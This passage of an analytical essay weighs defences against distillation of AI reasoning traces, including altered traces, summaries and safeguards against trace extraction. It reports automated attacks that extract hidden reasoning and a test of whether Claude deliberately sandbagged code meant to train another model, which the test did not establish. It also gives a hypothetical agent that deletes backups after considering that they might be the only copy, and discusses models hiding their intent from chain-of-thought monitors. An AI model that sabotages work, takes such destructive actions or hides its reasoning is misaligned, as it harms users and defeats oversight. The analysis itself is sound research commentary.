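| Traces used for distillation | 0.5B student before RL (%) | 0.5B student after RL (%) | 3B student before RL (%) | 3B student after RL (%) |
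|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher 10% worse | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher 30% worse | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher 86% worse | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

For the 0.5B student, RL erased the effect of the defence's two weaker settings. Before RL, these had lowered the student's score by 3 and 7 points, but afterwards students trained on the altered traces scored slightly higher than those trained on ordinary ones. At the strongest setting the damage persisted, and the student ended 6 points below one that had skipped distillation. However, that setting also removed 86% of the teacher's accuracy, which makes the teacher useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

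The word "break" overstates what this experiment shows. After RL, the 0.5B student trained on ordinary traces was only 0.3 points ahead of the one that had never seen a trace, so there was almost no benefit $B$ for a defence to remove. The result shows that RL can repair the harm done by altered traces, but not that a distiller gains much from them.

The defence held for the 3B student, which is a better test because ordinary traces gave it a benefit of 3.6 points after RL. RL widened the gap between students trained on ordinary and altered traces from 1.4 to 5.6 points at the weakest setting and from 4.5 to 6.5 at the next. Both students trained on altered traces finished below the one trained with RL alone, but this comparison is rough because the score for RL alone matches the one in the previous table, where the practice problems were easier. The comparison between ordinary and altered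 traces doesn't have this problem.

Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling "can in some cases be effective", and suggest that the 3B student may simply have had a worse teacher. That is possible, but students usually learn almost as well from solutions with wrong answers as from correct ones, so a 10% loss of teacher accuracy should not ordinarily matter so much. The title's claim that defences "easily break" is too strong, because it rests on two students with opposite results.

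The evidence is also narrow in other ways. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to run RL only on students with at most 3 billion weights, they tested only on maths, and antidistillation sampling was the only altered-trace method they tried. Ma and colleagues tested their method only with SFT. We don't know how well PART, DOGe, CALA, TARS or trace rewriting would work after RL.

### How RL can repair a badly taught student

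The most plausible explanation is that distillation and RL improve different things. Researchers measure the difference with pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A student that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail a single attempt, but with 128 attempts it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. RL can make those rare successes more common, as long as the student's success rate isn't zero.

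Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k for large $k$ more than RL did, while RL raised single-attempt accuracy more. Distillation therefore seems to widen the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and RL trains the student to solve them reliably. If a defence lowers the student's accuracy without narrowing this range, it will look effective right after distillation, but its effect will fade during RL.

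The training objectives may explain why the two methods differ. With teacher distribution $p_T$ and student distribution $p_S$, SFT on sampled traces approximately minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|p_S)$. RL with a small bonus for variety minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p^*)$, where $p^*$ is a hypothetical teacher that gives correct answers much higher probability. Suppose the teacher splits its attempts evenly between two correct methods, but the student uses one of them 99% of the time. The divergence that SFT minimises is then 1.61, while the reverse divergence is 0.64. SFT therefore pushes the student harder to learn the neglected method, even if some of its attempts are muddled. RL puts less pressure on a student that already has one method that works. Javaheri and colleagues use this theory to explain pass@k, but call that explanation speculative.

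The pass@k measurements come from students trained on ordinary traces, so applying them to altered traces is an inference. It may explain the 3B result. The Llama student was much weaker at these problems before training, so it may have depended on the traces to reach its first successes. If altered traces often failed to produce those successes, RL would have had fewer successes to reinforce. Measuring pass@k after training on altered traces, but before RL, would test this directly. If the explanation is right, a defence could last longest on problems far beyond the student's ability, which are also the ones a distiller most wants help with.

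### Can a distiller undo the changes?

A more general argument against altering traces is that any trace a person can still follow contains the reasoning, so a capable language model should be able to rewrite it in an ordinary form. Javaheri and colleagues add that the restored trace only has to teach about as well as the original, not match it. If RL follows, the trace may only need to teach the student well enough to succeed occasionally.

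The defender publishes $r'=f(q,r)$. If $f$ never turns two different traces for the same question into the same text, some function $g$ recovers the original, with $g(q,r')=r$. Reordering sentences or changing their vocabulary can meet this condition, but deletion can't because many originals could leave the same remainder. A distiller can still replace the deleted text with a plausible substitute, such as a correction that the fence solution might have contained, without knowing what the teacher wrote.

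The argument depends on the requirement that ordinary customers can read the altered trace without a decryption key, because whatever lets them follow it is also available to the distiller's models. The existence of $g$ proves little by itself, since encryption is also reversible and an encrypted trace is useless to anyone without the key.

The results for the different defences fit this argument reasonably well. PART keeps most of the original sentences, and its largest student probably kept most of the gain from distillation. The largest losses on GSM8K came from rewritten traces with a median length of two words, which no longer contain the reasoning and so can't be restored from the text alone. There are also signs that models can repair altered traces. *BRIDGE* trains even the student models to put shuffled steps back in order, and Javaheri and colleagues found that a weak model could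 expand reasoning summaries into useful training data.

None of this directly tests altered traces. Only Ma and colleagues seem to have measured how much a student recovers after a model has tried to restore the traces, and their paraphrasing test used an outdated tool.

Restoration also adds expense, though Javaheri and colleagues consider it cheap compared with RL. Occasional mistakes in the restored steps may not matter much, because students tolerate errors well. The harder requirement is that the restoring model has to understand the reasoning. Following a solution is easier than finding one, but on the most difficult problems a distiller's best model may be unable to do either. An alteration that an expert can follow but the distiller's model can't would still protect the trace, but only until the distiller gets a better one.

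## Is a summary safer than an altered trace?

If people can still read an altered trace, a distiller can use models to try to restore the original. A provider can avoid this by hiding the trace and showing a short summary of it instead, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done. But student models can learn from summaries too, and the provider still has to keep the original trace secret.

### What users see

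Suppose someone asks a model for the angle between the hands of a clock at 3:30. The trace might be:

> The minute hand is on the 6, which is 180° from the 12. The hour hand is on the 3, so 90°. The difference is 90°. Wait, by 3:30 the hour hand has moved halfway to the 4. Each hour is 30°, so it's at 90 + 15 = 105°. 180 − 105 = 75.

A provider might show this summary instead:

> I found the position of each hand, allowed for the hour hand's movement during the half hour, and subtracted to get 75°.

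The summary keeps the plan and the result but leaves out the false start and the calculations. A more detailed summary could add that the hands are at 180° and 105°. That would let the reader check the subtraction, but it would also give a distiller most of the solution.

OpenAI normally shows users the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools (other programs it runs). Tom's Hardware explains that the full trace reaches the customer's software only as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with each request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that Gemini's traces are "typically summarized" before they reach users.

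Javaheri and colleagues compared summaries from the three companies' APIs. Claude's were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose, while Gemini's contained many human-sounding expressions and frequent checking. Summaries can therefore contain quite different amounts of information, and a result for one provider's summaries may not apply to another's.

### No confirmed use of altered traces

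None of the three companies appears to have said publicly that it alters the reasoning it shows so that student models learn less from it. The closest statement is Google Threat Intelligence Group's mention of "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". Google doesn't say what these defenses change. They could alter the trace, but they could equally shorten the summaries or change the answers given to suspected distillers.

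In February 2026, Anthropic was still developing safeguards against distillation, and it didn't say that they would change the wording of traces. The American agencies recommend altering responses subtly, but that doesn't show that any provider does so.

Some users suspect that Claude deliberately does worse work when it helps with AI research. Xinya Du tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 also does so when its output will train another model, according to unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026). Some task descriptions gave no extra information, some said that the code would train a new model, and others added that no person would review it. On a task to speed up code for graphics processors, Claude's success rate fell from 92% with no extra information to 69% with both statements. But the gap narrowed in a larger repeat, and Du couldn't establish that the fall was real.

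In the repeat, Claude also did worse when it knew only about the training than when it knew both about the training and that nobody would check the code, which is odd if it was sabotaging its work. It found the right fix in all 81 attempts at a separate debugging task. Du didn't train a student on any of this code, so even a confirmed fall in quality wouldn't have shown that a student would learn less from it.

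### Exact traces against visible outputs

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of how much a hidden trace adds to what users can already see. Every training run started from the same pretrained student model. One version learned from the teacher's exact traces, and the other learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. The teacher's tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity, and the researchers wanted to know how much cyber skill each version would acquire.

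After SFT, the student trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on visible outputs. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after RL, the exact-trace student stayed ahead only at the highest inference budget tested, and the visible-output student did better at lower budgets. An inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use to answer, which largely determines how much it can write.

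O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, says that exact traces gave better results after SFT and "lightweight" RL, but omits the reversal at lower budgets, which matters for judging the defence. Asianet Newsable reports that the advantage after RL persisted at "higher inference budgets", which is consistent with OKDIARIO's account but less specific.

A student trained on exact traces may do worse at a low token budget because it has learned to write long ones. In an invented example, this student solves 25% of the tasks with a 5,000-token limit, because it often runs out of space, and a student trained on visible outputs solves 35%. With a 50,000-token limit, the first student solves 60% and the second 50%. In that case, hiding the traces protects the teacher only against a distiller who can let the student write long answers. This explanation is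 plausible because several experiments described earlier also cut off long solutions before they reached an answer, but OpenAI's result doesn't prove it.

OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The result after SFT supports this, but the result after RL does so only in part, because a distiller who wants a cheap model for everyday programming may lose nothing by training on visible outputs.

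For cyberattacks, though, the highest budget may matter most, because an attacker who needs only one way into a valuable system can let a model work on the problem for a long time. A student that performs better only with a large budget could therefore still be considerably more dangerous. But an advantage seen only at the highest budget tested could be partly chance, so it would help to know whether the advantage keeps growing at even larger budgets.

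### Anthropic's test without reinforcement learning

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also evaluates distillation, in section 5.1.1. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the section has two criteria. One involves roughly 10,000 transcripts, and the other involves uplift (the improvement in what a model can do) in coding, cybersecurity and biology.

Ten thousand transcripts is a reasonable scale for testing SFT. Li and colleagues got a large improvement in maths from 17,000 traces. But the largest campaigns that Anthropic alleges involved millions of exchanges, enough for a distiller to select the best ones or cover many more skills.

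Javaheri and colleagues list Anthropic's evaluation among those that measure a student immediately after distillation, without RL. In OpenAI's study, the advantage of exact traces was clearest at that point and became less consistent after RL. Anthropic's evaluation could therefore overstate how much hiding traces protects against a distiller who goes on to train the student with RL.

### Summaries after reinforcement learning

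The Oxford group led by Javaheri carried out the most direct academic test of summaries. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers ran the teacher themselves, so they could compare its full traces with summaries of the same reasoning. The summaries described each step in words and gave the key results, but left out the full derivations.

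The researchers used a language model to turn the summaries and answers into approximate traces, and trained the student on those. Right after distillation, this student did worse than one trained on the full traces. After RL, the two students scored almost the same on two tests of harder maths, and both did better than a student given RL without distillation.

The comparison leaves out GSM8K, an easier set of school maths problems. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably argue that distillers care most about problems the student can't already solve. But they also found that training on material from summaries sometimes made students forget more of what they knew about GSM8K than training on full traces did. The claim that the two kinds of training end up equal therefore applies to hard maths problems, not to everything the student could do before.

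They repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they had full traces as well as summaries, and students again did about equally well with either after RL. They had no full traces for Gemini, so their similar conclusion about its summaries is an extrapolation. They left out the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons and partly because they could run RL only on small students.

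Some of the benefit in these results may have come from the teacher's final response rather than the summary. The distiller had both, and a final response to a maths problem often includes a worked solution. If much of the benefit came from the final response, a provider would gain little by making its summaries vaguer.

### Why the studies disagree

OpenAI found that exact traces can retain an advantage after RL, while the Oxford group found essentially none. The studies differ enough that both results could be right.

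| | OpenAI | Javaheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Programming and defensive cybersecurity | Maths |
| Student | One pretrained model | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Alternative to full traces | Responses, summaries and tool interactions | Material derived from summaries and responses |
| After SFT | Full traces usually better | Full traces better |
| After RL | Full traces better only at the highest inference budget | Little or no difference on harder problems |

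One possible reason is the student's size. OpenAI's student was probably much larger, since a model with 3 billion weights can do little serious cybersecurity work. A small student may be unable to use the finer details of a full trace, in which case it loses nothing by learning from a summary. A larger student might learn from those details and keep the advantage through RL. Javaheri and colleagues say they don't know whether the information that summaries leave out matters more for large models.

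How much a summary reveals also depends on the task. A maths problem of the kind they used has a short solution, and a few intermediate results can reveal most of it. Someone looking for a flaw in a large program may reject dozens of ideas, and a brief summary can mention only a few. But the tool interactions in OpenAI's study remain visible. If a model searches a file, runs a test and edits a line of code, a student model can learn from these actions without seeing the thoughts between them. Javaheri and colleagues therefore expect summaries to reveal a lot in such tasks, though they didn't test this.

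The two groups also measured success differently. OpenAI varied the inference budget and found that which student did better depended on it. The Oxford comparison did not test a range of budgets, so it could have missed an advantage that appears only when a student can write at great length. Short maths problems are also poorly suited to revealing such an advantage.

OpenAI trained its second student on the outputs that users see, but a distiller can process those outputs before training. OpenAI's comparison may therefore underestimate what a capable distiller can learn without the hidden trace. O'Shei also describes the RL stage in OpenAI's study as light. A distiller with a large RL budget might close more of the gap, because RL can build on occasional successes.

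Researchers could settle the disagreement by training one large student on both kinds of material, using the same amount of RL, and testing it on maths and cybersecurity at several inference budgets.

### Keeping the hidden trace hidden

A summary protects the teacher only if distillers can't get the full trace. In 2026, outsiders extracted hidden traces from leading companies' models, and the companies changed their systems in response.

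OpenAI tested its changes with automated attackers, using six attacking models that adapt to the target model's responses. On average, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. OKDIARIO reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI says it is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra as well.

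Suppose each success yields one complete trace and a distiller wants 17,000 of them. The distiller would need roughly 31,000 attempts at a success rate of 54.0%, 1.9 million at 0.9%, and 8.5 million at 0.2%. Anthropic has alleged campaigns of this size, so large-scale extraction is still possible at the lower rates, but so many failed attempts would be expensive and easy to notice.

The rates come from OpenAI's internal tests. Both the model and the safeguards had changed by the later tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also chose the attackers, and a real distiller may find a method they didn't try.

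Anthropic measured actual extraction instead of success in a test. It said on 12 October that distillers were getting "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This measure is more relevant to the real threat, but it is self-reported and may omit tokens that went to distillers Anthropic didn't detect.

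Even with an accurate count, we wouldn't know how much worse the resulting students are. In the experiments with PART, training on a set with nearly seven times as many original traces raised one student's average by only about 6 points. That rough comparison suggests that a student could keep much of its improvement after a tenfold cut in data, at least on maths, while a hundredfold cut would probably reduce that improvement further.

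Anthropic's safeguards work on accounts as well as on single responses. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that checks for extraction, and penalties for persistent abusers, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, though customers whose work resembles an extraction attempt might be flagged more often than average.

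Javaheri and colleagues argue that providers need defences that analyse many related requests together. A single request for the steps of a proof may come from a mathematician or a distiller, and removing steps from the response would harm both. Thousands of similar requests from linked accounts are stronger evidence of distillation. They think existing systems mostly recognise such patterns after the distillation has happened, and that distillers make faster detection difficult by using many accounts.

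Guarding traces also has drawbacks. The Tribune reports that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. According to O’Shei, OpenAI's API now drops hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. O’Shei objects that users pay for these tokens and need them to tell when an automated process goes wrong.

Restrictions can also hinder outside safety testing. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

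Distillers who use the teacher as a grader don't need its hidden trace. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how they can ask it to explain its criteria, how it spotted errors and how it weighed them. The explanation is part of the visible response, so hiding the trace doesn't remove it. To prevent this, a provider would have to refuse the request or make the explanation less useful, which would also affect customers who want honest feedback.

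### Comparing the two defences

None of the experiments above trains the same student on summaries and altered traces from the same teacher. Ding and colleagues compared PART's traces with summaries, but only to measure how much information each preserved. PART's traces preserved far more, which helps readers and probably distillers too.

The closest comparison comes from two experiments by Javaheri and colleagues with Llama-3.2-3B. After RL, the student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling still scored 5.6 to 6.5 points lower than one trained on ordinary traces, while the student trained on summaries had almost closed the gap. At face value, the altered traces protected the teacher better than the summaries did.

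However, this comparison isn't fair, because the experiments used different teachers and the researchers processed the summaries before training but left the altered traces as they were. Antidistillation sampling also lowered the teacher's accuracy, while a summary doesn't change the answer, so a provider might reasonably prefer summaries even if they are a weaker defence.

Summaries are also easier to adjust. The provider can remove intermediate results, shorten the summary or show nothing, without retraining the teacher or guessing which student the distiller has. But every reduction also leaves the reader with less information. A vague summary may reveal less than one of PART's traces but also be less useful to someone trying to find a mistake.

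Altering a trace doesn't always remove the need to keep the original secret. PART, trace rewriting and TARS all alter an ordinary trace after it is generated, so a distiller who obtains the original bypasses the defence. A provider that used them would need the same protection against extraction as one that shows summaries.

Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and CALA leave no clean trace to steal, because the teacher writes the altered version directly. A provider could combine one of these methods with a summary, so that anyone who extracted the hidden trace would get poor training material. Users wouldn't see the strange words these methods sometimes produce, but they would still get the teacher's extra wrong answers.

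## What do altered traces cost legitimate users?

The easiest harm to measure from a defence is an increase in wrong answers, which most studies report as a fall in teacher accuracy. Altering a trace can also harm the people who read it, even when every answer stays the same.

| Cost to the user | Where it arises | Does teacher accuracy capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, CALA and PoE | Yes, for the kinds of problem tested |
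| Harder reading | Jargon from trace rewriting, junk words from antidistillation sampling | No |
| Missing steps | TARS and trace rewriting | No |
| Delay | PART, trace rewriting and antidistillation sampling | No |
| A displayed trace that isn't the reasoning behind the answer | PART, trace rewriting and TARS | No |

Javaheri and colleagues consider a 10% relative loss in accuracy too high for a real product. For a teacher with 90% accuracy, that loss would increase wrong answers from 10 to 19 per 100 problems.

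### What people use traces for

Someone checking a proof needs every step stated precisely, but doesn't need to know who wrote the steps or in what order the teacher thought of them. PART's traces should serve this reader reasonably well, although its user study only asked which traces seemed more informative. Someone learning a method also benefits from reading why an approach failed and how the writer noticed. TARS tends to delete these explanations, and the jargon in Ma and colleagues' best instruction would put off most learners.

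Developers read traces to find out why an agent (a model that carries out tasks using other software) did something wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups after writing this:

> The user wants the old logs gone. There are two folders, logs and logs-archive. Wait, the archive might be the only backup. The archive is older, so I'll delete that.

TARS would remove the third sentence. Without it, the developer would probably conclude that the agent didn't realise the folder might be a backup, and add a note explaining what the folder contains. But the agent had considered that possibility and gone ahead anyway, so making it ask before deleting anything would be a better fix.

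Protecting hidden traces also creates some difficulties for agent developers. Anthropic, like OpenAI, returns hidden reasoning as an encrypted block that the customer's software sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, accounts created since 31 August 2026 get an error on several models if they change the messages, tools or standing instructions before such a block. Some software makes these changes routinely, for example to shorten a long conversation. The developer can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude then continues without it and may write many more tokens. A provider that displayed rewritten traces would probably have a similar problem, because the teacher would have to get its original reasoning back or continue from the altered version.

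Safety auditors want to know what a model considered but left out of its answer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* observes that OpenAI's models "seem quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave" in their chains of thought. A model that rewrites traces to preserve only the logic of a solution could easily drop such a remark as irrelevant.

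Customers with permission to distil lose the most, because the defence removes what they paid for. The Frontier Model Forum lists advantages of authorised distillation, including models that run on a phone or laptop, respond faster and cost less to use. A provider can protect these customers by giving them the original traces, or by setting the strength of antidistillation sampling or CALA to zero for their accounts. With DOGe, the provider would have to keep the teacher's original last layer and use it for these customers.

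Full traces also have a drawback for users, because they can contain private information. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that summaries stop models from leaking memorised passwords and API keys. PART keeps most of the original sentences, so it would offer much less protection.

### What an altered trace can still show

Even an unaltered trace is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* found that full reasoning models usually gave the same answer before and after reasoning, so part of the trace may justify the answer instead of producing it. Traces still have some value as evidence, because the work on thought anchors suggests that some of the written reasoning affects the result.

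PART, trace rewriting and TARS add a further gap, because the customer doesn't read the text that the teacher used to reach its answer. PART can even make sound reasoning look suspicious. In the water tank example, the teacher calculated the time and then stated it, but PART's version opens with "Filling the tank takes 15 minutes". A reader who assumed that the teacher reasoned in this order would think it had guessed the answer and justified it afterwards.

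Trace rewriting can make bad reasoning look sound. Ma and colleagues' rewriter, for example, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. This helps a customer who only wants the answer, but an auditor would be reading the rewriter's reasoning and might credit the teacher with an ability it lacks.

With antidistillation sampling, DOGe and CALA, the teacher writes the displayed words itself before it answers. But a teacher that repeats "piston" 300 times and then gives the right answer presumably didn't rely on that word, so an auditor can learn little from the trace. DOGe raises another concern because it trains the teacher to write unusual traces. Redwood Research warns that training against a model's chain of thought gives people less reason to trust that reasoning, since the model may learn to leave things out. That warning applies less directly to DOGe, which rewards unusual wording rather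 than concealment. But in testing DOGe, Li, Tan and colleagues checked only whether the defended teacher was accurate and sounded natural, not whether its traces remained informative about its behaviour.

An altered trace can therefore still be used to check an argument, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it is poor evidence of the teacher model's confidence, what else the model considered or why it chose one action over another. Auditors who need that evidence would have to see the original traces, which a provider that uses PART, trace rewriting or TARS can keep and share with those it trusts. Methods that alter the trace during generation leave no original to share.

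### The same proof for a researcher and a distiller

Removing steps from a proof harms a researcher as well as a distiller, which Javaheri and colleagues call a problem of dual use.

They don't necessarily lose equally, though. Take a proof that 6 always divides n³ − n when n is a whole number:

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even, and one is a multiple of 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides the product.

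A provider might shorten it to this:

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), so 6 divides it.

When an altered trace leaves out steps of a proof, a mathematician can restore them in seconds, and so can the language model that a distiller uses to expand short solutions. The omission most hurts people who are learning to write proofs. If the proof is new and difficult, the mathematician may also be unable to restore the steps, but then the distiller's model probably can't either.

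The researcher can also ask a follow-up question about the one step that matters, whereas a distiller has to ask about thousands of proofs. Omitting steps therefore raises the distiller's costs, but probably not enough to stop a company that can afford millions of exchanges.

Javaheri and colleagues also argue that a provider that makes its responses worse will lose customers to its competitors, because users prefer a better model with weaker defences to a well-defended one that is harder to use. This is plausible for answers but less so for traces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold full traces already, so a customer who dislikes this can't avoid it by switching between them.

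### Restricting some topics or some customers

Providers could limit the harm to legitimate users by restricting only dangerous subjects. Javaheri and colleagues consider this sensible for cybersecurity. They cite safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions and reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to distil its skills in that field. A provider could likewise show full traces for algebra homework and alter them only for work on software vulnerabilities.

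Altering traces only on dangerous subjects affects fewer legitimate users, though security researchers may have good reasons to ask the same questions as attackers. It also doesn't stop a distiller who wants general reasoning ability. And if OpenAI is right that harmless programming work can teach skills useful for attacks, it is unclear which subjects count as dangerous.

The other way is to alter traces only for suspected distillers. Suppose distillers control 1,000 of a provider's million accounts, and the provider's detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. It flags 900 distillers' accounts and 999 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the accounts given altered traces belong to honest customers. This is still far better than altering the traces of all 999,000 honest accounts.

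Altering a trace is a milder penalty than a ban, so the provider may be tempted to act on weaker evidence. If 1,000 of its million accounts belong to distillers, and it raises its detection rate to 99% but then wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, it will alter the traces of 990 distillers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* links Anthropic's reported false positive rate of less than 0.1% to classifiers that screen individual requests. The rate therefore doesn't show how many honest customers encounter the safeguard, although it looks like the rate in the first example.

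If each of the 999,000 honest accounts sends 1,000 requests, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 999,000 false alarms. If these were spread at random, they would affect about 63% of the honest accounts at least once. If they all fell on people whose every request resembled an extraction attempt, they would affect only 999 accounts. The real pattern is probably closer to the second case, because most customers never ask a model to repeat its reasoning. The few who do, such as researchers who study how models reason, would then get most of the false alarms.

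False alarms can also cost customers money. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. KultureGeek notes that Anthropic's figures for the new safeguards have not been independently audited.

A detector also can't catch a distiller who never opens an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought conversation logs from third parties with legitimate accounts. If only suspected distillers get altered traces, those logs contain unaltered ones. Altering everybody's traces would close this gap, but it would also harm honest customers, which selective defences are meant to avoid.

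### The case for distillation

How much inconvenience is acceptable depends on how harmful distillation is, and some people think it does more good than harm. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that models learning from other models is how open-source AI works. Since all AI models draw on human knowledge, he thinks developers should protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". He also warns that the United States can't lead in open-source AI if it restricts distillation.

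Meta has an interest in this argument because it plans to release more open-source models. Fortune (2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who calls Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agrees with him about the importance of open-source AI. In the essay, Zuckerberg also supports export controls on chips to slow foreign developers and says that even a two-month lead is very valuable, yet free distillation would help those developers catch up.

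His principle doesn't rule out hiding or altering traces, because a right to learn from whatever one can observe doesn't oblige a provider to show its model's reasoning.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues more carefully that distillation isn't theft. A distiller doesn't take the model's weights or code. Copyright protects an AI system's output only if a person contributed enough to it, and ordinary outputs are hardly trade secrets when anyone with an account can obtain them. Sokhansanj would rather governments and developers act against false identities and ban evasion. He fears that new property rights in model outputs would entrench a few companies that themselves learned from everyone else's work.

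Part of this argument is now out of date. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the trade-secret case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. By October, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such extraction.

He also doubts that distillation matters as much as developers claim, because DeepSeek makes some of China's best models, yet Anthropic attributed comparatively few exchanges to it. But Li and colleagues' student model improved greatly after training on only 17,000 traces, so a modest number of exchanges can have a large effect.

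The developers accept distillation in general but object to unauthorised copies that lack equally strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeats this complaint. Its main example, which the Tribune reports, is GLM-5.3. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, used American models to give GLM-5.3 its skill at cyberattacks. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in that field.

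The rating is evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but not that distillation made it dangerous. Sokhansanj proposes that the government study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models provide the same help. If distillation adds little, giving millions of customers worse traces will be hard to justify.

### Should users know?

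American security agencies advise providers to alter suspected distillers' responses subtly, which works best if those customers aren't told. Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026, but aimed it at customers building competing models. It said in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that it would limit the model's usefulness for such work without informing the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The second figure includes the safeguard's intended targets, so it is not a false positive rate, although it resembles Anthropic's later one.

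*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives a good reason for secrecy. An attacker who sees a warning learns that the attempt failed and can adjust the next one, while a slightly worse answer reveals much less. But honest customers can't report a mistake they don't know about, so the provider has less information and less incentive to correct its errors. Other users who get a bad answer may also wonder whether the provider made it worse on purpose.

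After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation that hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly and were quicker to release with few false positives, whereas visible ones have to withstand probing. A provider that makes its safeguards visible may therefore flag honest customers more often. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that Anthropic had switched them to a weaker model while they were checking the maths in a published machine-learning paper. They said the weaker model's work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

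Altering only the trace is less serious than making the model's work worse, because the customer still gets the same answer. But a customer who thinks the displayed text is the model's actual reasoning may rely on it, like the developer who misdiagnoses why the backups were deleted. Providers should at least say in their documentation that they edit displayed reasoning and may reorder or remove steps. This would do little to weaken the defense, since distillers already check for countermeasures and the notice wouldn't reveal which accounts are under suspicion.

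A general notice works best when the provider alters every trace. If it alters only suspected distillers' traces, nearly all customers will see original traces, but none can be sure that theirs are original. A provider could promise original traces to customers whose identity it has verified, such as safety researchers, but a distiller might then try to buy those customers' logs.
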